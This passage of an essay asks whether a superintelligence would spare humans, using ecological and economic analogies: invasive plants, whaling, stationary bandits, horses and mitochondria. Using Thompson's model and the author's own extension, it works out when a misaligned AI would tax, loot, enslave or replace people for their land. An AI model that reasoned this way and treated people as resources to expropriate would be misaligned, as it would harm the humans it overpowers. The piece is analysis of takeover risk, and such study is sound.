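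Catford and colleagues note that the fossil record also shows few extinctions, if any, from competition when large numbers of species migrated to new continents in prehistoric times. One explanation is that the newcomers faced the same trade-offs as the natives, so none of them could be better at everything.

The native plants survived even though they were of no use to the invaders, which is the best evidence in this debate that a stronger agent can coexist with a weaker one it doesn't need. Anyone who compares AI to an invasive species has to accept that most invasive competitors have not driven another species extinct.

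Ecologists who expect more extinctions reply that not enough time has passed. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, divide the route to extinction into six thresholds:

1. Deaths and departures outnumber births and arrivals.
2. At least one population has no living plants left, only dormant seeds or roots.
3. At least one population has lost its seeds as well.
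4. No living plants remain anywhere, only dormant seeds or roots.
5. The species survives only in cultivation or in seed stores.
6. Nothing is left.

No native plant is known to have reached the sixth threshold, extinction, entirely because of invading plants, but there is plenty of evidence that invaders push natives past the earlier ones. Where the climbing vine *Clematis vitalba* invaded a site in New Zealand, researchers could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after 26 years. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees. Extinction is also hard to confirm because the seeds of some species can survive in the soil for centuries.

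Ecologists call extinctions that are already on their way an extinction debt. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (Gilbert and Levine, 2013) describes how invading plants shrink the patches where natives can still grow, so the natives make fewer seeds, and how the invaders make it harder for those seeds to travel between patches. Even when extinction is certain, it can take hundreds of years. Catford and colleagues expect competitors to take tens to hundreds of generations to eliminate a native species. Since most introductions happened in the last 200 years, they think it plausible that most of the resulting extinctions are still to come.

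The worked example shows how long the delay can be. The weaker species starts at 600, grows by at most 3% a year, and faces a rival already at its full numbers. As before, α and β are both 0.1.

| Rival's carrying capacity | Threshold for α | What happens to the weaker species |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | Settles at about 505 |
| 6,100 | 0.098 | Falls to one animal in about 4,800 years |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | Falls to one animal in about 270 years |
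| 100,000 | 0.006 | Falls to one animal in less than 14 years |

After a century beside the rival with a capacity of 10,000, about 35 of the weaker animals would still be alive, so a biologist visiting then could truthfully report that the invader had not caused an extinction.

The reply is good but hard to test, because nobody can refute a prediction of extinction in 300 years until the 300 years have passed. The declines are well documented, but the extinctions are mostly model forecasts. People may also remove the invaders before the predicted extinctions happen.

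For humans and AI, the size of the gap in capability matters more than the average outcome of past introductions. A plant that competes slightly better than its neighbours may take centuries to displace them, as in the table's second and third rows. The last row covers a competitor whose capacity has grown a hundredfold.

### Do humans have a niche of their own?

Bengio and colleagues' comparison of AI to an invasive species holds only if humans and AI need some of the same physical resources. Their needs differ more than those of two squirrel species. People need food, fresh water, breathable air and mild temperatures. AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, and it could run in a desert or perhaps in space. If it expanded only into places where nobody lives, humans and AI could coexist, as competing microbes can in separate patches.

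But the niches overlap in energy and land. Solar panels can cover a field that used to grow wheat, and farms need fuel and fertiliser. Under Chesson's account, a small overlap would let humans withstand a large disadvantage but not an unlimited one. The overlap might also grow, because a superintelligence, unlike *Paramecium*, could look for new ways to use anything that people use.

AI also avoids some of the trade-offs that limit plants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, while copying an AI system takes only computing resources. AI can therefore reproduce great skill faster than people can. Like the plants in Catford and colleagues' simulations, AI has an outside supply, because companies keep building data centres for it.

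### Turning energy into computing

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes a well-known argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and it would be more profitable to save AI for its most valuable uses. In ecological terms, he is describing a niche difference, since a shortage of computing power limits AI but not people.

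He admits that the argument fails if energy is the limit. In the full essay on his blog, Noahpinion, he writes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel, electricity or even food. He gives two examples of markets sending a vital resource to richer buyers elsewhere. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

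An AI can displace people without malice. Suppose a field can either grow food for ten people, who can pay a total of 2,000 a year, or hold solar panels that would earn 5,000 a year by powering an AI. An owner who wants only the highest income will choose the panels. If the ten people own the field, they can keep growing food, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns the land and whether the law protects that ownership.

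Smith doubts this will happen, partly because most governments would probably limit AI's energy use, or tax its owners, before letting their citizens starve. Turning energy into computing power is also very hard. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that the main obstacles lie in chip-making rather than energy.

The second reason is the weaker one over the long run, because it rests on how hard it is for people to make chips, and a superintelligence might be much better at making them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will probably be the lasting limits, because investment cannot create more of them. Its author guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.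 People could still live well on other income, such as returns on property.

Smith's first reason is political. It may well be right, but it relies on laws to protect people where the self-interest of the AI or its owners would not. When he reposted the essay about two years later, he named AI's demand for land and energy as the real economic danger and called for laws to limit data centres. In the competition equations, such a law would cap K₂. In the worked example, any cap below 6,000 would save the weaker species for as long as the cap held.

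### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep the power to pass and enforce such laws. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people could lose control of their societies step by step, without any AI seizing power.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend their rights.

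Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest societies of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This dependence resembles the feedback between predator and prey. If AI did the work, a society could neglect its people and keep running.

They expect this to happen through ordinary competition. A company that insists on human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals and loses business to them. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, so people fall further behind. As money moves from workers to the owners of AI, companies can more easily influence the laws that might have slowed the change. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

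Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. They might live comfortably on benefits or investments while most economic activity served purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy, because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Relative disempowerment resembles the position of red squirrels on a protected island, and absolute disempowerment resembles their displacement from most of England.

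This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long halt would leave people with work to do and therefore with bargaining power. Voters might also keep control of governments even after their work was no longer useful. Retired people already keep their vote without working, although their countries still depend on other people's work.

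Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Smith about timing. Both sides think that limits on AI's use of land and energy could protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to gradually lose the power to impose them as AI takes over the work. People defend the red squirrels' islands for them, but would have to set limits on AI themselves, while governments still depended on people.

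## Whaling and the limits of foresight

Unlike snakes, squirrels and vines, whalers could foresee what they would lose, and scientists warned them decades before the whales ran out. Whaling therefore tests whether a strong party with foresight will spare a weaker one that it profits from.

### The decline of the blue whale

Until the late nineteenth century, blue whales were too big and fast for whalers to hunt systematically. That changed after about 1865, when the Norwegian Svend Foyn developed a cannon that fired explosive harpoons from a motorised boat. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt describes how whalers using Foyn's system wiped out local populations off northern Norway and then moved to other seas. In 1904 they set up a station on South Georgia, an island near the Antarctic.

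At first whalers had to tow the whales to shore or to a factory ship moored in a sheltered harbour, and Britain controlled the best sites. It limited the number of boats, banned the killing of calves and their mothers, and charged for licences. In the mid-1920s whalers began to use factory ships with a ramp at the stern to haul whales aboard on the open sea, so they no longer needed British harbours or licences.

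In the 1927/28 season, 17 factory ships and 61 catcher boats killed 14,000 whales in the Antarctic. Three years later, 41 factory ships and 200 boats killed more than 40,000, and over 80% of the oil came from blue whales.

The whalers had warning of the danger. In 1929 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, told the League of Nations that the industry's growth was "a real menace to the maintenance of the stocks of whales". It warned that the industry itself would suffer, and urged governments to act before the research was complete.

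Before whaling, there were 235,000 to 307,000 Antarctic blue whales, according to *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA*. Whalers killed more than 345,000 between 1904 and 1972, by which time fewer than 400 were left. *Historical baleen plates indicate that once abundant Antarctic blue and fin whales* notes that blue whales had been legally protected since the mid-1960s, but Soviet fleets kept whaling illegally.

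The Antarctic blue whale barely survived whaling. UW News' *As Antarctic blue whales advance along the road to recovery* (2026) reports a new University of Washington estimate that the population grew from about 418 in 1973 to 4,018 in 2024. The 2024 figure is very uncertain and still only 1.9% of the number before whaling.

### Why each fleet took more

The 1929 warning did little good because no fleet could reserve the whales it spared for itself. Economists call this open access, meaning that anyone may take from a resource that nobody owns.

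Suppose that 20 fleets are equally likely to catch any given whale. A fleet that spares one has a one-in-20 chance of catching it later. Even if the fleet cares as much about the distant future as about today, the spared whale would have to become 20 whales before the fleet could expect to catch one in return. At 5% growth a year, that takes about 61 years. Predators that limit how much they eat face the same problem when their neighbours don't.

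In 1932 the British and Norwegian whaling companies, which then had a virtual monopoly in the Antarctic, agreed on limits that cut catches to about two thirds of their peak. Holt thinks their main aim was to raise the price of whale oil, which had collapsed because they had produced too much. The agreement soon broke down when Unilever, which produced and traded whale oil, abandoned it. German and Japanese fleets then joined the hunt, and in 1937/38 the catch reached 46,000 whales. By then over 40% of them were fin whales, a smaller species, because blue whales were becoming scarce.

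Governments made the next attempt to limit the catch in 1946, when they signed the convention that set up the International Whaling Commission, with an Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale or two fin whales. The convention did not allow the commission to divide the limit among countries or ships. The season closed for everyone once the fleets together reached the limit, so each fleet tried to catch as much as it could before then. Between 1949/50 and 1951/52 the number of catcher boats grew from 216 to 270, although the total catch stayed at about 16,000 units.

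The rules also encouraged whalers, unlike Slobodkin's wolf, to hunt the animals that the population could least spare. Gunners earned bonuses for oil, so they targeted the largest whales, especially pregnant blue whales.

In 1954 the commission's scientists thought that a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable. They expected the commission to refuse such a large cut, so they recommended 14,500 as a first step, but the commission did not accept that. A year later it voted to reach 14,500 in stages. The Netherlands used its right to opt out of the lower limit, and most other members followed. The commission finally set 14,500 for the 1956/57 season, which was still well above what its scientists thought might be sustainable.

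The whaling fleets were subsidised predators, like the snake on Guam. They lived on other whales, and could kill a rare blue whale when they came across one. Between 1961 and 1979, factory-ship expeditions in the Antarctic caught 89,500 fin whales and 118,300 sei and Bryde's whales, but only 2,200 blue whales. If the fleets had depended on blue whales, scarcity might have protected the last few hundred, because searching a whole ocean for them would have cost too much.

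Whale oil had substitutes too. American soya crops helped bring down its price in the late 1930s, and another price collapse in 1968 was one reason Norway gave up Antarctic whaling. *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982) dates the main improvement in conservation to a new policy in 1975. By 1980 bans protected most species of baleen whale, the group that includes blue and fin whales.

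### An owner who prefers money to whales

Replacing open access with a single owner would not necessarily have saved the whales. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that even a sole owner, who would bear the whole loss when the whales disappeared, may choose extinction if the owner wants only to maximise profit.

The journalist Jeremy Cherfas reported on the whaling commission's meetings and could not understand why whalers had almost wiped out the animals their income depended on. He found the explanation in Clark's papers: "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

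Clark's reasoning treats the whales as an investment. Suppose that N whales live in a sea with a carrying capacity of K, and that they follow the logistic equation, so that their number grows by this much a year:

rN(1 − N/K)

The owner can catch that many every year without reducing the stock. One extra whale left alive adds r(1 − 2N/K) to the yearly growth. If the owner kills it and invests the money, the return is the discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future gains against present ones. Leaving out the cost of catching whales, the owner earns most when the two returns are equal:

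r(1 − 2N/K) = ρ

N = (K/2) × (1 − ρ/r)

With a discount rate of zero, the best stock is half the carrying capacity, which gives the largest sustainable catch. If the whale population grows at 5% a year, an owner with a discount rate of 2% keeps 30% of the carrying capacity, and an owner with a rate of 5% or more keeps no whales.

In a hypothetical sea of 200,000 whales, each worth 1 unit of money, the owner kills some at once, invests the proceeds and lives on the interest plus the yearly catch.

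| Whales kept | Yearly catch | Yearly income if money earns 2% | Yearly income if money earns 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 8,500 |
| 60,000 | 2,100 | 4,900 | 10,500 |
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

At a 6% discount rate, an owner who correctly foresees the extinction and counts every future catch that is lost still ends up richer by killing every whale.

Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, notes that Clark's model became the framework for most later work on the subject. Much of that work is about when Clark's result holds. Even the last animals must be worth catching, because the owner stops hunting once they cost more to find than they would fetch. Sinn (1982) argued that, under an assumption about harvesting that goes back to the economist H. Scott Gordon, even a very slow-growing species should not go extinct. Clark found, however,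 that if the last animals are still profitable to catch, a discount rate above twice the species' maximum growth rate is enough for extinction, even when costs rise as the animals become scarce.

An owner also has reason to hunt more slowly if a big catch lowers the price, because killing a large stock all at once then brings in much less than the table suggests. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) studied benefits that do not rise in proportion to the catch. They found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best choice only if the stock is initially small. An expected rise in the price also favors keeping whales alive, because a living whale then becomes more valuable in addition to producing offspring.

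Patience does not always save a species either. Some populations cannot recover once they fall below a minimum size. According to Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, the sole owner of such a population does best to harvest it to extinction if the stock is small enough, whatever the discount rate.

Nobody knows whether a sole owner would have exterminated the blue whale, because estimates of the population's growth rate differ. The University of Washington's figures imply that it has grown by about 4.5% a year since whaling ended, and at that rate an owner with a discount rate of 6% would keep no whales. But *Capture-recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate* (Olson, Kinzey and colleagues, 2025) reports growth of 10% or 11%. At 10%, the same owner would keep a fifth of the carrying capacity. If the ocean can hold 240,000 blue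 whales, that is about 48,000, more than a hundred times as many as the whaling fleets left alive.

The history of whaling is therefore much better evidence about competition than about sole ownership. The companies of 1932 came closest to acting as one owner, and they cut their catches, though mainly to support the price of oil. A single AI that controlled everything would not face the competition that the fleets faced, but it could still be in the position of Clark's owner, who would earn more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

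### Olson's stationary bandit

Unlike whales, people work, and they work less if someone takes everything they make. A ruler who wants as much as possible from them therefore has a reason to leave them something.

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, built a theory of government on the difference between roving and stationary bandits. He had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but fought off roving bandits. Feng's subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything worth taking. A stationary bandit stays, keeps other thieves out, and gets more in the long run by taking only a share.

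For example, suppose people would produce 100 units a year if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by 1. An 80% tax brings in 80% of 20, or 16, while a 50% tax brings in 50% of 50, or 25, which is the most any rate can raise. A ruler who cares only about revenue would therefore stop at 50%.

Olson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the country, since its losses are partly his own. He gains by keeping order, banning murder and building whatever makes his subjects more productive. If he takes a third of their income, he'll spend on such things until the last dollar raises their income by three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. Butler made almost the same comparison when he imagined machines keeping people as people keep sheep.

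The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any property worth more than the tax it yields in that year, and one with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson notes that kings and dictators have confiscated property and repudiated debts almost too often to count. They can promise not to, but nobody in the country is strong enough to enforce the promise.

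Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson assumes a profit-maximising ruler, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection seems right about many human dictators, but it may apply less to an AI that wants resources for some fixed goal, because such an AI would have a reason to calculate as Olson's ruler does.

Olson's remark that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves matters more for AI. He says captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. The stationary bandit protects people only as long as they produce more than it takes to keep them.

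### Thompson's model of a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025, revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position and then weakens that position step by step.

If people can punish theft, and they lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it, the AI trades with them. If it is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less, the AI skims, taking little enough for them to stay. If they have nowhere to go, it taxes them as Olson's ruler does, leaving enough for them to go on producing. The alternative to taxing is looting, which means taking everything at once and getting little afterwards.

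The AI taxes rather than loots if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what it gets from looting in the first year, s is what it gets in each later year from people it has looted, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is today's value of 1 unit received a year from now. It equals 1/(1 + ρ), so a discount rate ρ of 10% gives a δ of about 0.91. The left side is next year's loss from having looted, in today's terms, and the right side is this year's gain.

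Suppose that looting brings 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing brings 30 every year. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least 0.78. The AI doesn't need much patience to prefer taxing, since it will tax if its discount rate is below about 29% a year.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same people. In that case, people can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance.

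He concludes that full confiscation, the worst outcome, is the AI's best choice only if three conditions hold at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He acknowledges that the alternatives are still unpleasant. An AI that enslaved people would feed, treat and educate them if that made them more productive, and its self-interest would protect them only from cruelty that served no purpose.

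Thompson's model improves on the claim that a powerful, misaligned AI must destroy people, because it makes explicit what the AI would gain and lose. But whaling suggests caution about rivalry between AIs. In the model, competition protects people because each AI is the only thief in its own territory and people can choose where to live. Competition between whaling fleets devastated the whales. If the AIs could raid one another's territory, people would be in the same position as whales on the high seas, which any fleet could hunt.

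### When the land is worth more without people

Killing the whales did not make the ocean more valuable to anyone, but getting rid of people would free farmland, water and energy for a superintelligence to use. Thompson's model excludes this gain because it assumes that looting always brings in less than taxation from the second year on.

The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, adds replacement as another option. In the first year the AI removes the people and builds on their land, at a net cost of C after counting anything it seizes. In every later year the land earns it V. Taxing brings in T every year, including the first, so replacement is more profitable than taxation if

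(V − T)/ρ > T + C

The left side is the value today of all the extra income in later years. The right side is what the AI gives up in the first year.

Let C be 100 and V be 40, with the other payoffs as before. The table gives the value today of everything the AI would ever earn from each choice.

| Discount rate | Loot | Tax | Replace | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 125 | 105 | 0 | Loot |
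| 10% | 200 | 330 | 300 | Tax |
| 5% | 300 | 630 | 700 | Replace |

An impatient AI loots people, as Thompson says, and a moderately patient one taxes them. An AI with a discount rate below about 7.7% replaces them, because it will accept a large cost now for a slightly higher income forever. Patience therefore works against the weaker party here, although it protects people in Thompson's model and whales in Clark's.

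If people pay more in tax (T) than their land and energy could earn without them (V), the AI never replaces them, however patient it is. The tax cannot exceed what people produce beyond their own needs, but V should rise as the AI finds better uses for land and energy. In the example, once V reaches 70, the AI either loots or replaces people instead of taxing them, whatever its discount rate.

A high enough C, the cost of removal, would protect people too. At a discount rate of 5% and a V of 40, the AI leaves them alone if C is above 170. People could raise C by being hard to defeat, but C would presumably be lower for a more capable AI. Neither protection therefore gives the AI a stable incentive to leave people alone.

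It is also unclear how patient a superintelligence would be. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But Clark's owner discounts the future because money invested elsewhere grows. An AI whose robot factories could double their output every two years would earn about 41% a year by reinvesting what it took from people, so it might loot even if it expected to live forever. When that growth slowed, its discount rate would fall, and it might then gain more by taxing people and, as the rate fell further, by replacing them.

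### How Thompson's paper answers this

One of the paper's two replies is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Thompson argues in a footnote that even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it would leave that work to them because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere.

Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to keep people alive if doing so takes no resources the AI could use. Suppose one person makes as much zinc in a day as the AI could make with an hour of computing. Leaving the zinc to that person frees an hour for something better. But if the land and energy that keep the person alive could run the AI's computers for two more hours a day, the AI gains an hour a day by doing without the person, however valuable an hour is. Noah Smith made an exception for energy when he used comparative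 advantage to argue that people would keep well-paid jobs.

Thompson's other reply concerns an AI that needs nothing people make. He says it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to do less harm, if the deal is cheap enough to define and enforce. Greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay.

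But people who have a reason to pay may still be unable to pay enough. In the example, they would gladly give up everything beyond bare subsistence to stay alive, yet that comes to at most 30 a year, and the AI could earn 40 from their land.

Threatening to stop work wouldn't help people either. In Thompson's one-chance case, the AI pays in advance only if β ≥ I/E, where E is what it gets from trade, I is what it gets from ignoring people, and β is the discount factor for the short wait until delivery. If trade brings 50, β has to be at least 0.6 when ignoring people brings 30, and at least 0.96 when it brings 48. Since β is always below 1, even a very patient AI won't trade if ignoring people brings it at least as much as trading with them. In Thompson's model people then live on what they make for themselves, which they can do only if the AI has left them the land.

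## Horses, mitochondria and other partners that stopped being needed

The whalers and Clark's imaginary owner profited from killing the weaker party. In a mutualism, the stronger party profits from keeping its partner alive, which should make that partner safer. Some very unequal mutualisms have lasted a long time, and people who are hopeful about AI often cite them. Other mutualisms ended when the stronger partner found a substitute.

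### Bees and baboons

People could probably exterminate honeybees, but they build hives, treat the bees' diseases and move colonies to orchards because bees make honey and pollinate crops. Human technology has advanced enormously since people began keeping bees, and people still keep them. This is evidence that a partnership can survive a growing gap in capability.

Beekeepers set the terms, though. They decide which bees breed, take honey and feed the colony sugar syrup in its place, and kill queens they no longer want. They also look after only the bees that work for them, which does little for the thousands of wild species.

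In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of geladas, monkeys closely related to baboons, and leave the young alone although they would be easy prey. The usual explanation is that wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and that the monkeys may get some protection from other predators. A wolf that killed a young gelada would gain one meal and might lose its access to the herd. But wolves and geladas are fairly close in strength, so the monkeys can retaliate against a wolf that attacks.

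Neither case shows what happens when the stronger partner no longer has a use for the weaker one. Farmers don't yet have a machine that pollinates orchards more cheaply than bees, and the wolves haven't found an easier way to catch rodents.

### Horses and tractors

Butler predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines what horses were to people. At the time people could hardly do without horses, and for another half-century their numbers in the United States kept growing. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for horses and mules together:

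| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The number of horses in America peaked in 1915, then fell by 88% in 45 years. Americans had already been buying cars for years before the peak, so rising demand for horses did not show that they were safe.

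Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, explains why farmers switched from horses and mules to tractors. A tractor did more work in less time, and a 1943 study in the South found that using one instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to 50% for some jobs. In 1940 there was one tractor for every four farms and two work animals per farm. By 1956 there was about one tractor per farm and less than one horse or mule.

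Calculated from Csorba's figures, the decline sped up from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. Tractors first replaced teams of several animals pulling heavy machines. Horses and mules lasted longest at light work such as planting, and on small cotton and tobacco farms where labour was cheap and a tractor cost too much. About two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days that year, so most of these farmers would have lost little without them.

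Owners could reduce the number of horses by breeding fewer, without killing any. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reports that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. On farms, 43% of horses were at least ten years old and 11% were under four. Slaughter became more important later. According to Csorba, 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 were used for animal food, rising to about 49% by 1956, mostly for dogs and cats.

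People were not hostile to horses, which pulled as well in 1950 as in 1915, and many owners were fond of them. That fondness saved some horses and later helped their numbers recover. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* gives a recent estimate of 6.7 million, about a quarter of the peak, and Kilby says that most are now kept for recreation or companionship. If Anyone Builds It argues that even this many remain partly because technology is limited, since more people would have given up horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

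Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and foresee being replaced, which weakens the comparison. But these abilities are sources of power, and the argument from need is supposed to work without them.

### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Mitochondria are a much better case for the optimists. They are small compartments inside the cells of animals, plants, fungi and many microbes, descended from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. In most of these cells, they use oxygen to get energy from food. Few partnerships in nature have lasted longer or spread more widely.

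The bacteria that became mitochondria lost between 1,000 and 3,000 genes, which either disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus, according to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016). The host now makes most of the proteins in a mitochondrion, so a mitochondrion could not live alone.

Microbes that live where there is little oxygen often have shrunken mitochondria, some of which produce no energy. Biologists long thought that every such microbe still needed its mitochondria to make iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of iron and sulphur atoms that many essential proteins contain.

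Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, found an exception in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. They found none of the genes that mark the presence of mitochondria in its genome, although the same methods readily found the genes for other parts of the cell. They did find genes for making iron-sulphur clusters, which an ancestor had acquired from bacteria and which allowed the cell to make the clusters without a mitochondrion.

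It is hard to prove that a species has no mitochondrion, but later evidence supports that conclusion for *Monocercomonoides*. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (2026) compared 203 species, and *Monocercomonoides* had the fewest proteins that looked mitochondrial. It had 23, about 0.1% of its total, and they probably have no mitochondrion to work in.

In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) found no sign of mitochondria in two related gut microbes either, which dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. More distant relatives that live freely in water have the same bacterial genes but still have a reduced mitochondrion. Its only essential job seems to be supplying small carbon groups that the cell uses to make methionine, a building block of proteins. The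 gut microbes no longer have the chemical cycle that uses these groups. Novák and colleagues suggest that moving into an animal's gut may have made the cycle, and therefore the mitochondrion, unnecessary.

A good substitute for the mitochondrion's main job was therefore not enough for the cell to lose it. The mitochondrion lasted as long as the cell had some other use for it. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* also makes its iron-sulphur clusters outside its mitochondrial remnant and gets no energy from it, but has kept the remnant, probably to make sulphur compounds for the tough cysts in which it spreads. Karnkowska and Hampl call the loss of such a compartment extremely rare.

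If AI depended on people in as many ways as cells depend on mitochondria, people might remain useful for a long time. But a cell can't look for substitutes. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had to acquire the right bacterial genes by chance before they could do without mitochondria. AI companies, by contrast, employ thousands of people to automate human tasks, and a superintelligence could do that work faster.

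### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that people could keep well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of medical work. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000. If it does the engineering and leaves the patient to the human, together they produce $2,200. The AI is five times better at medicine than the doctor, but an hour it spends on medicine produces $1,000 less than an hour of engineering.

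The human doctor has the comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI does by practising it. Smith also answers the objection that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything else means giving up more. People in such a society might happily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

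Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, and Smith admits that it did not save them. They took up city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them, and both became more valuable for other purposes. Smith says feed wasn't the main problem, because it had become cheaper.

The same can happen to the doctor, which is why Smith makes an exception for energy. Suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead provide a twentieth of the AI's computing power. At first, that would produce another $100 of engineering, so she is worth keeping for the $200 she produces. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and she doesn't, the same land and energy would produce $1,000 of engineering, so keeping her would cost five times what she produces. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says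 that humans would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory". Smith's richer patients would help her only if the value of her work rose as fast as the value of the land and energy she uses.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this underestimates what ants could offer. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, drive other insects off crops, or mend things in places too small for human hands. They could also agree to leave a house before its owner buys poison.

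Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which is less than a human cleaner would charge. She thinks nobody hires ants because nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it. An AI could easily talk to people, so the comparison with ants doesn't show that it would refuse to trade with them.

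She is right about that, and it removes a popular argument for pessimism. But she also points out that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. If a robot could clean the cafeteria for $1 a day, the ants would lose the job even if they could talk to people. Being able to communicate also makes it easier to give orders, and people mostly own dogs even though they communicate with them fairly well.

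### Mohseni's model of bargaining

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) works out how much an AI would leave to people if it bargained with them over resources. Mohseni asks whether people would end up better off than before AI existed, as mutualism requires, whereas Thompson asks when a superintelligence would tax people rather than loot them.

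People and AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. Their welfare is:

1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. If AI raises s to 5, they need a share of only 0.2 to reach the same welfare, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. They are better off than before AI if their share is above 0.2 and worse off if it is below.

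The AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces from one unit of resources with human help. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human help. An AI that works with people produces κ(1 − x), and an AI that takes everything and works alone produces κθ. If it doesn't care about people, it gains from working with them only when:

x < 1 − θ

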